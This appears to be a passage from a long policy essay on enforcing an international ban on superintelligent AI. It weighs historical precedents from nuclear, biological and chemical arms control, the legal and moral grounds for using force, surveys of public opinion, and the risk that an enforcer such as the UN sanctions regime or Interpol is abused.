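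In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but no other site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran says inspectors can return to the bombed sites only after the war has ended permanently and Washington has given it what it wants.

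The strikes set Iran back. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said he saw no sign that it had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. But inspectors, who visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, now cannot say where 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent is, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They also don't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. This doesn't prove that Iran has diverted anything, as Libnanews notes, but it does mean that the attackers know less about the material that worried them most.

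Military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. When the State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran also objected, saying the reward could turn inspectors into spies. The draft AI treaty would use inspectors, informants and military strikes together, and a government that feared the strikes would have good reason to keep the inspectors out.

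### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the weapons but provides no inspections. It then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

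Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a country can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No country made a formal complaint. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The American and British governments pressed Moscow in private because they did not want to embarrass Mikhail Gorbachev while negotiating with him about Germany and nuclear weapons. In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. A plan for mutual visits broke down within a few years, and foreign inspectors never saw Russia's main military laboratories.

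This is the most worrying precedent for an AI ban. A founding member violated the treaty for almost two decades, hid the work among legitimate research and faced almost no penalty. A defector exposed the programme, and the collapse of the state weakened it.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. President Barack Obama had warned Syria a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. He prepared to bomb the country and then asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by mid-2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction.

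This was a remarkable result for a threat that the United States never carried out. But it depended on Russia wanting to prevent an American attack, and it was incomplete because Syria had kept some of its weapons. In April 2017 Syrian government aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. Three days later the United States, on its own authority, fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. That November Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN team that identified who had carried out such attacks.

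Members of the convention worked around the veto. In 2018 they voted to let the convention's secretariat assign blame, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Losing those rights mattered little to a government fighting for survival. President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

Single states acted fastest in these cases, within days in 2017, but one of them also invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. The Security Council achieved most when none of its permanent members protected the violator, as in Iraq after 1991, or when the protector wanted a deal, as in Syria in 2013. It could do nothing about the Soviet Union, a permanent member itself. Whether a violator had a powerful protector mattered at least as much as the enforcer's legal powers. That is a problem for an AI treaty, because its most likely violators are the great powers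 and their allies.

### Applying a treaty at home

Governments sign treaties, but companies and local officials have to follow them. One objection to an AI treaty is that Chinese institutions could weaken it even if the leadership meant to comply. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and they can hardly shut down a company that senior officials want to succeed. Local governments also have reasons to protect an AI company that brings in investment and prestige.

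In 2016, during China's campaign against air pollution, officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into monitoring equipment to make the air look cleaner. Compliance improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams into the provinces. Foreign inspectors might help the central government in the same way, by telling it what local officials conceal.

China's ban on bitcoin mining is a closer parallel to AI, since mining also takes specialised chips and a lot of electricity. When Beijing cracked down in 2021, China's share of the world's mining fell from almost half in the spring to zero in July, according to researchers at the University of Cambridge. By January 2022 it was back to about a fifth. Some miners had apparently carried on and disguised their locations. The crackdown closed the big, visible sites within weeks, but even a determined government with strong police could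 not find all the small ones. Training an advanced model is harder to spread across small sites, at least for now.

The harder problem in China is that the leaders might change their minds. No independent court or opposition party could make them keep their promise.

The United States' promises are fragile too, even though it has courts and an opposition. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political agreement, as Obama did with Iran, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Elizabeth Saunders, introducing the discussion of Miller's book, wrote that Trump's reversal of the Iran deal showed how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by the other political party. Even a ratified treaty may not last, since presidents have withdrawn from several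 on their own authority, including, in 2002, the treaty limiting missile defences.

American courts do not always enforce treaties. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush ordered the states to comply. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that neither the ruling nor the president's order bound Texas unless Congress passed a law to enforce the ruling. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, later that year. Congress would likewise have to pass a law before federal agents could seize chips or close a laboratory under an AI treaty.

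Congress can also weaken a treaty in the law that implements it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but the 1998 American law that implements it lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. If Congress copied that clause into an AI law, the president could keep inspectors out of Nevada even under a treaty that gave no member a veto.

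China might therefore keep a treaty in force while its officials ignored violations, whereas the United States might enforce one strictly but stop after the next election. Negotiators could ask both countries to pass the necessary laws before the treaty took effect and to give inspectors the same access in every province and state. This would expose many loopholes early, though later legislatures could still change the laws.

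### How far the cases apply to AI

None of these cases tests a world authority. The closest attempt to create one, the Baruch Plan, never got beyond negotiation, and the inspectors in Iraq could act only while the great powers supported them. A permanent authority might punish violators more reliably than the Security Council has, but it might fail for the same reason if it relied on the states it judged for soldiers.

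The record is also incomplete. It includes only the violations that someone discovered, and the Soviet programme suggests that large ones can stay hidden for years. It is just as hard to count the times a government complied because it feared punishment.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect each part of the formula. A country with nuclear power stations attracts attention from foreign governments and has more to lose from sanctions. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) argues that this is why so few such countries have tried to build a bomb. Countries that import their AI chips would be similarly vulnerable, and chip controls already exploit this. But a country can copy a finished model, which it cannot do with uranium, so a strike on the data centre may come too late. The gain from cheating could also be greater than that from a first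 nuclear bomb. The time to respond could be much shorter, since a breakout in AI might take weeks, whereas North Korea took fourteen years to get from the first discrepancy to a nuclear test.

These differences make punishment less useful and prevention more useful. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare prevention to an employer withholding tax from wages, and punishment to the state pursuing the worker for the tax afterwards. For AI, withholding would mean licensing chips before anyone can use them, or building them so that they will not exceed the cap. A company that could not run the forbidden training would not need to be deterred. But a government that makes its own chips could leave the safeguard out, and other governments would again have to decide whether to punish it.

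## By what right anyone may enforce

A government that seizes another country's chips or bombs its data centre claims a right to do so. Other governments may reject that claim, as Iran rejects the right of the United States and Israel to strike its nuclear sites. They may then refuse to share intelligence, join sanctions or open their airspace, so the right to enforce matters even to someone who cares only about stopping ASI.

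### The right to rule and the belief in it

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when bodies such as the WTO have the right to rule. They divide this right into two parts. The institution's officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing those who break them. The people and governments under the rules must also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule.

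Suppose Brazil thinks a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is too low. It should still keep to the cap while arguing for a higher one if the enforcer has the right to rule. But if the enforcer merely has power, Brazil's only reason to comply is fear of getting caught.

Belief in the right to rule is a separate matter, and it is all that opinion polls can measure.

Buchanan and Keohane do not require an institution to be fully just to be legitimate. They reason that people disagree about what justice demands, and that progress towards it needs working institutions. An enforcer of AI restrictions would need this allowance, because any that governments might realistically create would treat somebody unfairly.

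### Consent of states

Most international law rests on consent, so a treaty binds only the states that sign it. This gives weak countries some protection, since a stronger neighbour cannot simply announce a rule and punish them for breaking it.

Buchanan and Keohane think the consent of states is not enough to confer a right to rule. Many governments violate their own people's rights, and a dictator who signs a treaty cannot pass on a right to rule that he never had. They also oppose requiring every state's consent as a way to protect weak states, because it would give every tyranny a veto and because weak states have more to fear from strong ones acting outside institutions than inside them. The veto is a worse problem for a ban on ASI, because if all 193 members of the UN had to agree, any one of them could refuse and host the forbidden project.

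The consent of democracies counts for more, but it isn't always freely given, since few countries can realistically stay out of the WTO, or out of a treaty that controls their supply of chips. Buchanan and Keohane therefore argue that a legitimate institution should normally have the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but that this consent isn't sufficient. One democracy's objection need not make an institution illegitimate. Their example is a democracy that wages an unjust war and opposes the body set up to restrain it. Supporters of a ban would say the same of a democracy that insisted on building ASI, but the comparison works only if they are right about the danger.

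### Consent of the people affected

Another view is that the people who bear the consequences matter more than governments. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports on a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". The signatories do not ask for public consent before the ban is imposed.

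One argument for treating an ASI project differently from a ban is that the project might kill people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a ban leaves them roughly where they are. But a ban also affects patients whose diseases better AI might have cured and poor countries that hoped to grow faster.

Nobody knows how to ask everyone in the world whether they consent to an enforcer. A world referendum would need free campaigning in countries that forbid it, and India and China alone have more than a third of the world's people. Buchanan and Keohane do not require global democracy, because there is no worldwide public that debates common problems through shared institutions. As a partial substitute, they want institutions to explain their decisions publicly and give outsiders enough information to challenge them.

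### How each arrangement measures up

Besides the consent of democracies, Buchanan and Keohane propose three main criteria. An institution must not persistently violate the least disputed human rights, such as physical security. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better. And its conduct must broadly match its stated aims and procedures. As an example of a mismatch, they mention research showing that the International Monetary Fund was more lenient in the 1990s toward borrowers with powerful patrons.

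Outsiders also need the means to check all this and to argue that the institution should answer to different people. If officials refuse to provide those means, Buchanan and Keohane think outsiders are entitled to suspect the worst, as a buyer would be if a used-car dealer wouldn't let a mechanic look at the engine.

The more of these conditions an institution meets, the stronger its claim. But the conditions were meant for bodies that mostly do not use force, so an enforcer that might bomb a data centre ought to meet a stricter standard.

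A dominant state has a weak claim to enforce restrictions. Its allies may consent, but the countries it restricts do not. Its conduct would match its stated aim only if it stopped building dangerous AI itself. Washington also failed the test of openness by being secretive about its order against Anthropic's models. The best defence of such an enforcer is that no treaty is available, and that defence no longer holds once rivals seriously offer to negotiate one.

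Mutual sabotage hardly fits the criteria, because nobody rules. Engineers in China and the United States have no duty to accept the other country's attacks on their servers. When attacks are covert, the public also cannot judge whether a government is honest when it claims self-defence.

Treaty enforcement does best on consent, at least when states sign. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, the United States and China could later change the rules for everyone, so a democracy such as Japan would have consented to the original rules but not to the changes. The rival draft comes closer to continuing consent because ten seats on its fifteen-member council are elected. Openness would be difficult under either draft because inspectors learn military and commercial secrets, and publishing the details of a forbidden training method would help the next violator. An independent panel with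 access to secret files could review decisions and publish its conclusions, though the public would have to trust the panel.

A world authority would need the strongest justification. It would compel states as states compel citizens, and people usually expect a body with that much power to answer to voters and courts. A treaty can create courts, but Buchanan and Keohane doubt that the conditions for worldwide democracy will exist in the foreseeable future. An authority confined to AI would have less power than a world government, so it may need less democratic backing. But it would still send armed inspectors into countries whose voters could not remove its directors.

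### Necessity

Someone who sees a neighbour about to set fire to a block of flats may stop him without asking him or the other tenants for permission. Supporters of forcible action against ASI projects can similarly argue that if a project might kill everyone, the lack of a treaty is a poor reason to let it finish.

Some theorists accept part of this argument. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) holds that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from a fair agreement. Buchanan and Keohane would excuse an institution that fails one or two of their main criteria if there is no workable alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it has the means and the will to correct its faults. The last condition rules out an enforcer that cites an emergency to justify its power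 and then makes no effort to share it.

A government that claims an ASI emergency can't see the danger directly, the way someone can see a lit match. That government usually gathers the evidence, interprets it and benefits if a rival's project closes. In 2003, American officials were confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and they were wrong.

Even an honest government will make many mistakes if most suspects are harmless. Suppose it investigates 100 foreign projects, of which 10 are dangerous. If it identifies nine of the dangerous ones but also misjudges nine of the 90 harmless ones, half of its 18 attacks will be mistakes. If it must first convince a second body that is equally accurate and makes its errors independently, it will on average attack about eight dangerous projects and one harmless one. The second check prevents about eight of the nine wrongful attacks but lets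 about one more dangerous project through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a missed project would do. If it would end the human race, a government may prefer nine wrongful attacks, but some of those attacks could start a nuclear war.

Necessity also does not determine who may act. If American fear of a Chinese project justifies an attack, so does Chinese fear of an American project. A government that is building ASI itself cannot easily claim that ASI is too dangerous for anyone to build. It would have to argue that only its rival's version is dangerous, which requires separate evidence about the rival.

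Necessity is a weak basis for permanent rule, but it can justify a narrow emergency power for a government that has accepted the limits it enforces on others, shown its evidence to someone with no stake in the result, and tried milder measures first.

### What the law says about force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Chapter VII lets the Council identify a threat to peace and respond with sanctions or military force.

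The ban on threatening force is a problem for mutual sabotage. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so is the threat to use it. Publicly promising to bomb any laboratory that automates its research could therefore break the law even if no attack follows. Governments dispute how the rule applies to cyberattacks, though an attack that physically destroys equipment is widely seen as a use of force.

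Training a model is not in itself an armed attack, so a government that wants to strike first must rely on anticipatory self-defence, which many lawyers accept when an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces burned in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

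A preventive attack uses force against a danger that is not yet imminent. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that governments had to adapt the idea of imminence to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Two years later a UN panel rejected preventive attacks by states acting alone. It said that a state with good evidence of a distant threat should take its case to the Security Council, because allowing one state to act alone would allow all states to do so.

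Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, suggested a middle position in 2012 for attacks by armed groups. In his view, whether an attack is imminent depends partly on its probability and scale, and on whether there will be another chance to stop it. This view could support a strike on an ASI project shortly before it finishes, if the attacker had good evidence that the owner meant to use the system as a weapon. It gives much weaker support to a strike motivated by fear of losing control of the system, because a laboratory that intends no harm but may cause a disaster by accident is not preparing an armed attack.

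International law has a separate plea of necessity for such cases. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". Hungary cited environmental dangers to make this plea after it abandoned a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled against it. The court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is certain enough, and said that the state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. A state that helped to cause the danger cannot use the plea, which would exclude a government that had been racing to ASI. The plea also cannot excuse aggression, but it might excuse a lesser breach, such as cutting off chip exports that a trade agreement protects.

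An AI treaty could change some of this among its members. Governments have agreed in advance to possible intervention before. The African Union's founding act of 2000 lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still holds if the government objects when the intervention comes. But a treaty cannot remove the rights of a country that never signed it, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Bombing the small country outside Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would still be legal only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission.

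The Security Council has the legal power to go much further. In 2004 it ordered every state, including those that had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It could declare large training runs a threat to peace and cap them worldwide if nine of its fifteen members voted in favor and no permanent member vetoed. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it can vote on enforcement against itself. The Council could therefore enforce an AI ban against almost any state, but the states most likely to break the ban are permanent members and could veto enforcement against themselves.

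Some people conclude that breaking the law can be right. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the UN Security Council's approval to stop violence in Kosovo. An independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo as a precedent when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. A government that attacks an AI project on the same reasoning should expect others to use that reasoning too.

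### Two classes of state

States have long put up with an unequal rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because they exploded a nuclear bomb before 1 January 1967. All other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear energy peacefully, and Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

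India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its politicians have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The treaty's 1967 cutoff for recognised nuclear states is hard to defend on principle, since a bomb tested in 1974 is no more dangerous than one tested in 1964. The political scientist Joseph Nye defended the inequality in the 1980s on practical grounds. If spreading the bomb makes nuclear war more likely for everyone, a country without one can reasonably prefer an unequal treaty to no treaty. This is a good reason to keep the treaty, though it gives the five recognised nuclear states less reason to disarm.

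The five have cut their stockpiles far below the Cold War peak, but none has given up its weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, so most members evidently think the bargain is worth keeping, or that leaving would do them too much harm.

The resentment has hindered inspections to some extent. After 1991 the IAEA drew up an additional protocol giving inspectors wider access. Brazil refused to sign it, and declared in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt also stayed out, pointing to Israel's weapons. Both governments had other motives, such as Brazil's wish to protect industrial secrets, but the unequal bargain gave them an argument that other countries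 found respectable.

An AI treaty led by the United States and China could be fairer than the NPT in one way, since the two leaders would face the same training cap as everyone else. But decision-making would be less equal, because the two-seat council could rewrite other members' obligations over their objections, a power the NPT does not give its five nuclear powers. The treaty's fairness to latecomers is also open to dispute. American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had trained before the cap, along with most of the chips, while a country such as Nigeria could never train an equivalent model.

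Many governments already feel left out. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. Adding seats for them would slow the council's decisions. An easier concession would be to guarantee latecomers access to existing models and computing power, roughly as Article IV of the NPT promises for nuclear energy. That access would have to be reliable, because a benefit that the United States could withdraw during a trade dispute would look like another means of control.

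### What people say they would accept

In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) report a survey of about 42,000 people in 17 countries, conducted between 2017 and 2021. One group was asked only whether they supported a world government. A second group read that it would be democratic, so that "people worldwide would be represented through free and fair elections" or in other ways. A third read that it would have "the right and the power to deal with global issues", such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth read both descriptions. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the differences between the groups show the effect of the wording.

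| Proposal | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| World government, unspecified | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

Majorities in 16 of the 17 countries backed the fourth version, including about 71 percent in China and 56 percent in Russia. Support was weakest in the United States, the country whose cooperation an AI ban needs most, where 55 percent opposed this version and 70 percent opposed an unspecified world government. People in poorer, less free and less powerful countries tended to be more favourable.

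These figures probably overstate what people would accept in practice. None of the descriptions mentioned taxes, soldiers or rulings against the respondent's own country, and respondents had no neutral option. Nearly a third of the Americans did not answer. The questions also did not mention AI. But the survey is evidence against the assumption that people everywhere oppose the idea.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety rather than innovation, but only about three points more likely if it favoured international rather than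 national rules.

Views differed among the countries in that average. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. The proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, but not limits on developing it. The preference for international rules was strongest for war, the closest of the three to an ASI ban.

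Another American survey suggests more openness to sharing control. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 adults through RAND in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale of importance, 78 percent gave six or more to having a responsible body monitor the most capable systems. When asked whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" those systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among the rest, over half chose either a multinational partnership or a government-business partnership. Yet 72 percent also rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more, and those most worried about China leaned towards the US government or private firms. Because the question was about running advanced AI, the answers are more relevant to a joint project like MAGIC than to a body that enforces restrictions.

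A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, points the same way. Americans put international scientific organisations among their top choices to decide how superhuman AI develops, along with national regulators and independent scientists. In the same research, 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever.

Americans were still highly concerned about AI in autumn 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Slightly under half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China. None of these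 results shows that Americans would let foreign inspectors into a military base, let alone accept a ruling against their government.

Direct questions about a worldwide ban are rarer. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked people whether they supported "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train smarter-than-human AI. But the paper measures support for bans by averaging the answers with those to two other questions, one about sentient robots. Pollsters could learn more by specifying who would enforce the ban and what people might have to give up, for example by asking whether they would still support it if a foreign majority could close a laboratory in their own country.

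### Does legitimacy make anyone comply?

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution should be more stable if people support it for moral reasons, because self-interest shifts with circumstances and threats lose credibility. They do not test this claim, and testing it is hard. Governments tend to call a rule legitimate when it suits them, which is also when they are likely to comply, so approval and compliance would rise together without either causing the other.

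Laboratory experiments can separate the two. In 2010 the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had groups play a game in which each player gained by not cooperating. The groups voted on whether to fine players who didn't cooperate, and a computer sometimes overrode the vote at random. Players cooperated more when they had chosen the fine than when the computer had imposed the same fine, even after allowing for differences between people who voted for fines and those who didn't. This is good evidence that having a say can matter in itself. But the players were students with a few dollars at stake, so the result may not apply to defence ministries.

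The evidence about states is less clear. In 1992 the Security Council banned flights to and from Libya, which had refused to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Many African governments came to see the sanctions as unfair, since Libya had offered a trial in a neutral country. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the flight ban unless the United States and Britain accepted such a trial. They accepted in August, and Libya surrendered the suspects the following April. The political scientist Ian Hurd argues that the sanctions weakened because states no longer thought them fair. Libya had also given money to several African governments, so perceived unfairness was probably not the only cause.

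Courts can withdraw cooperation too. The Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected backers of al-Qaida in 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the measure that applied the freeze to him, because he had never had a chance to answer the evidence. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the next year to review such listings. A body enforcing AI restrictions that blacklisted researchers on secret evidence could meet the same resistance from judges, even in countries that supported the restrictions.

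Governments also seem more willing to support a war when the Security Council has authorized it. The Council authorized the war to free Kuwait in 1991, and other governments paid most of the American costs. When the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's approval in 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops cross its territory, and the United States paid most of the cost itself. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had their own obvious reasons to pay in 1991, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to the Council's approval.

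In these cases, legitimacy mattered mainly to the governments whose help the enforcer needed, and much less to the accused. By winning that help, legitimacy can deter even a violator who doesn't care about anyone's right to rule. Suppose others have a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation and a 50 percent chance of punishing a violation they detect, and the penalty is three times the violator's gain. The expected penalty is 0.9 times the gain, so the violator still expects to benefit from cheating. If a fairer procedure persuades a few more governments to join in, and the chance of punishment rises to 60 percent, the expected penalty becomes 1.08 times the gain, enough to remove that benefit.

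The effect would be smallest against the United States or China, which need less help from others and can punish countries that help their opponents. Public opinion at home might matter more there. An American president who had signed a treaty that voters regarded as fair would lose support if they learned that the president was hiding a project in Nevada. A Chinese leader would have more to fear from officials who had come to believe that the project could kill them too than from voters.

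## How an enforcer could become a tyrant

An enforcer can win people's trust and later abuse it. To stop forbidden AI projects, its staff would need to know where the world's chips are, who the best researchers are and what they are working on. The same information would help a government find a dissident or ruin a foreign company.

Officials could extend the enforcer's powers to new purposes, one member state could use those powers against its own opponents, or a faction could take control of the whole body. All three have already happened in international organisations.

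### Powers that spread

In 1999 the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze the money of the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden. The next year it added bin Laden and his associates. In January 2002, after the Taliban had lost power, it stopped requiring a connection with Afghanistan, so its sanctions committee could list supposed supporters of al-Qaida anywhere in the world. In 2015 it extended the list to Islamic State. The Council had a good reason for each step, but within sixteen years sanctions meant to pressure one government had become a lasting system for punishing individuals without trial.

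At first the system had almost no protection against mistakes. All fifteen members of the Council sat on the committee. A name went on the list if none of them objected within a few days, and came off only if all of them agreed, so a government that had accused someone could keep him there indefinitely.

Yassin Kadi, the Saudi businessman listed in October 2001, needed almost twelve years to clear his name. In 2005 a lower EU court ruled that it had hardly any power to review what the Security Council required. The EU's highest court disagreed in 2008. It could not overrule the Council, but it held that EU measures had to respect basic rights even when they carried out a UN order, and it gave the EU three months to fix its measures against Kadi. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen.

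He sued again and won in 2010. The UN took him off its list in October 2012, after its new ombudsperson reviewed the case. In July 2013 the highest court upheld his victory, finding one accusation too vague to answer and no evidence for the others.

Youssef Nada, a businessman in his seventies, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian village of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. Swiss prosecutors investigated him and dropped the case in 2005, but Switzerland kept applying the UN travel ban, so he could hardly leave the village until the committee removed his name from its list in 2009.

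Kadi won because his money was in a place where judges could overrule officials. A researcher blacklisted by an AI enforcer might live somewhere without such judges. Even if she won after twelve years, her skills would be badly out of date.

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan imagined a global environmental agency with enough power to do its job. Because so much of the economy affects the environment, the agency would end up running a good deal of its members' domestic policy, and it could eventually turn into a political union. An AI agency could grow in the same way, since banks, hospitals and newspapers all use data centres. If inspectors were already reading data centre logs to find forbidden training runs, governments could ask them to look for child abuse images as well, and later for whatever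 they chose to call extremism.

### Using the enforcer against opponents

Interpol connects the police forces of 196 countries but has no officers who make arrests. A member can ask it to issue a red notice, a request for police elsewhere to find someone and, if their own law allows, arrest that person. No country has to act on a notice, but some treat one as grounds for immediate detention, according to Davies's *Interpol Red Notices and transnational repression*. Interpol's constitution forbids activities of a political, military, religious or racial character.

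Interpol issued about 1,200 red notices in 2000 and almost 12,000 a year two decades later, according to the CSCE, a US government commission that monitors human rights. In January 2026 the French investigative outlet Disclose and the BBC reported on thousands of leaked Interpol documents. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes* puts the number of notices in circulation at 86,000 and says Interpol has published fewer than a tenth of them. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* reported that Russia had the most in September 2024, with 4,817, followed by Peru with 4,457 and Tajikistan with 3,493.

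A high count of notices does not prove abuse, because a country may simply have many fugitives. Better evidence comes from Interpol's complaints commission, which reviewed 194 files linked to Russia in 2024 and found that nearly half broke the rules. But people with a strong case and a good lawyer are the most likely to complain, so the share among all Russian notices may be much lower. The group Freedom House documented only 11 political uses of Interpol's channels in 2025. Peters & Peters' *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026) explains that this count misses unpublished requests. Interpol's reviewers identified 2,462 files in 2024 that did not comply with its rules, though some of these may not have been political.

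Governments can evade the reviewers by using a less closely watched channel. Belarus was already under extra supervision when it reported a car belonging to Veronika Tsepkalo, an opposition figure, as stolen. Police arrested her at the Albania-Greece border in August 2024 and took the car. Interpol later deleted 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from its database, according to Disclose.

Democracies have misused Interpol's red notices too, though less often. Japan obtained one in 2012 for Paul Watson, an anti-whaling campaigner. He spent five months in prison in Greenland in 2024, and Interpol deleted the notice only in 2025, after acknowledging that the case had political elements.

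When a country repeatedly breaks the rules, Interpol can check its requests more closely or suspend its access. Interpol officials say these measures are meant to improve a country's conduct rather than punish it, and that they work. One official described a country where 30 to 40 percent of notices over six months had broken the rules, many of them aimed at activists and critics. Within two years of supervision, the figure had reportedly fallen to zero. The official did not name the country. Magri, Bromund and Grossman (2026), in *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL*, object that this secrecy protects abusers' reputations and leaves courts and asylum officials unable to tell whether Interpol treats its members alike.

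Interpol put Russia under special checks after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 but has recently eased them, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*. Turkey has faced no such measures, although an internal memo from January 2025 said that more of its files broke the rules than most countries' did. China does not appear to face any either, according to the ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists.

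Interpol's members are adding to its tools. At a meeting in Hong Kong that began on 30 November 2026, they voted unanimously to make permanent the Silver Notice, which helps police to trace money, houses and other assets abroad. A pilot had traced or identified more than $55 million. Leung's *Interpol adds Silver Notice to track criminal assets across borders* (2026) reports that Ben Keith, a lawyer who challenges red notices, welcomed the tool but warned that autocratic governments might use it to hunt dissidents. ABC Color's *Interpol aprueba en Hong Kong un marco unificado para acelerar la captura* (2026) reports that the members also agreed to connect national border and police systems to Interpol's databases for real-time checks. The purpose is still to catch criminals, but these changes will also spread false accusations faster and do more harm to the people accused.

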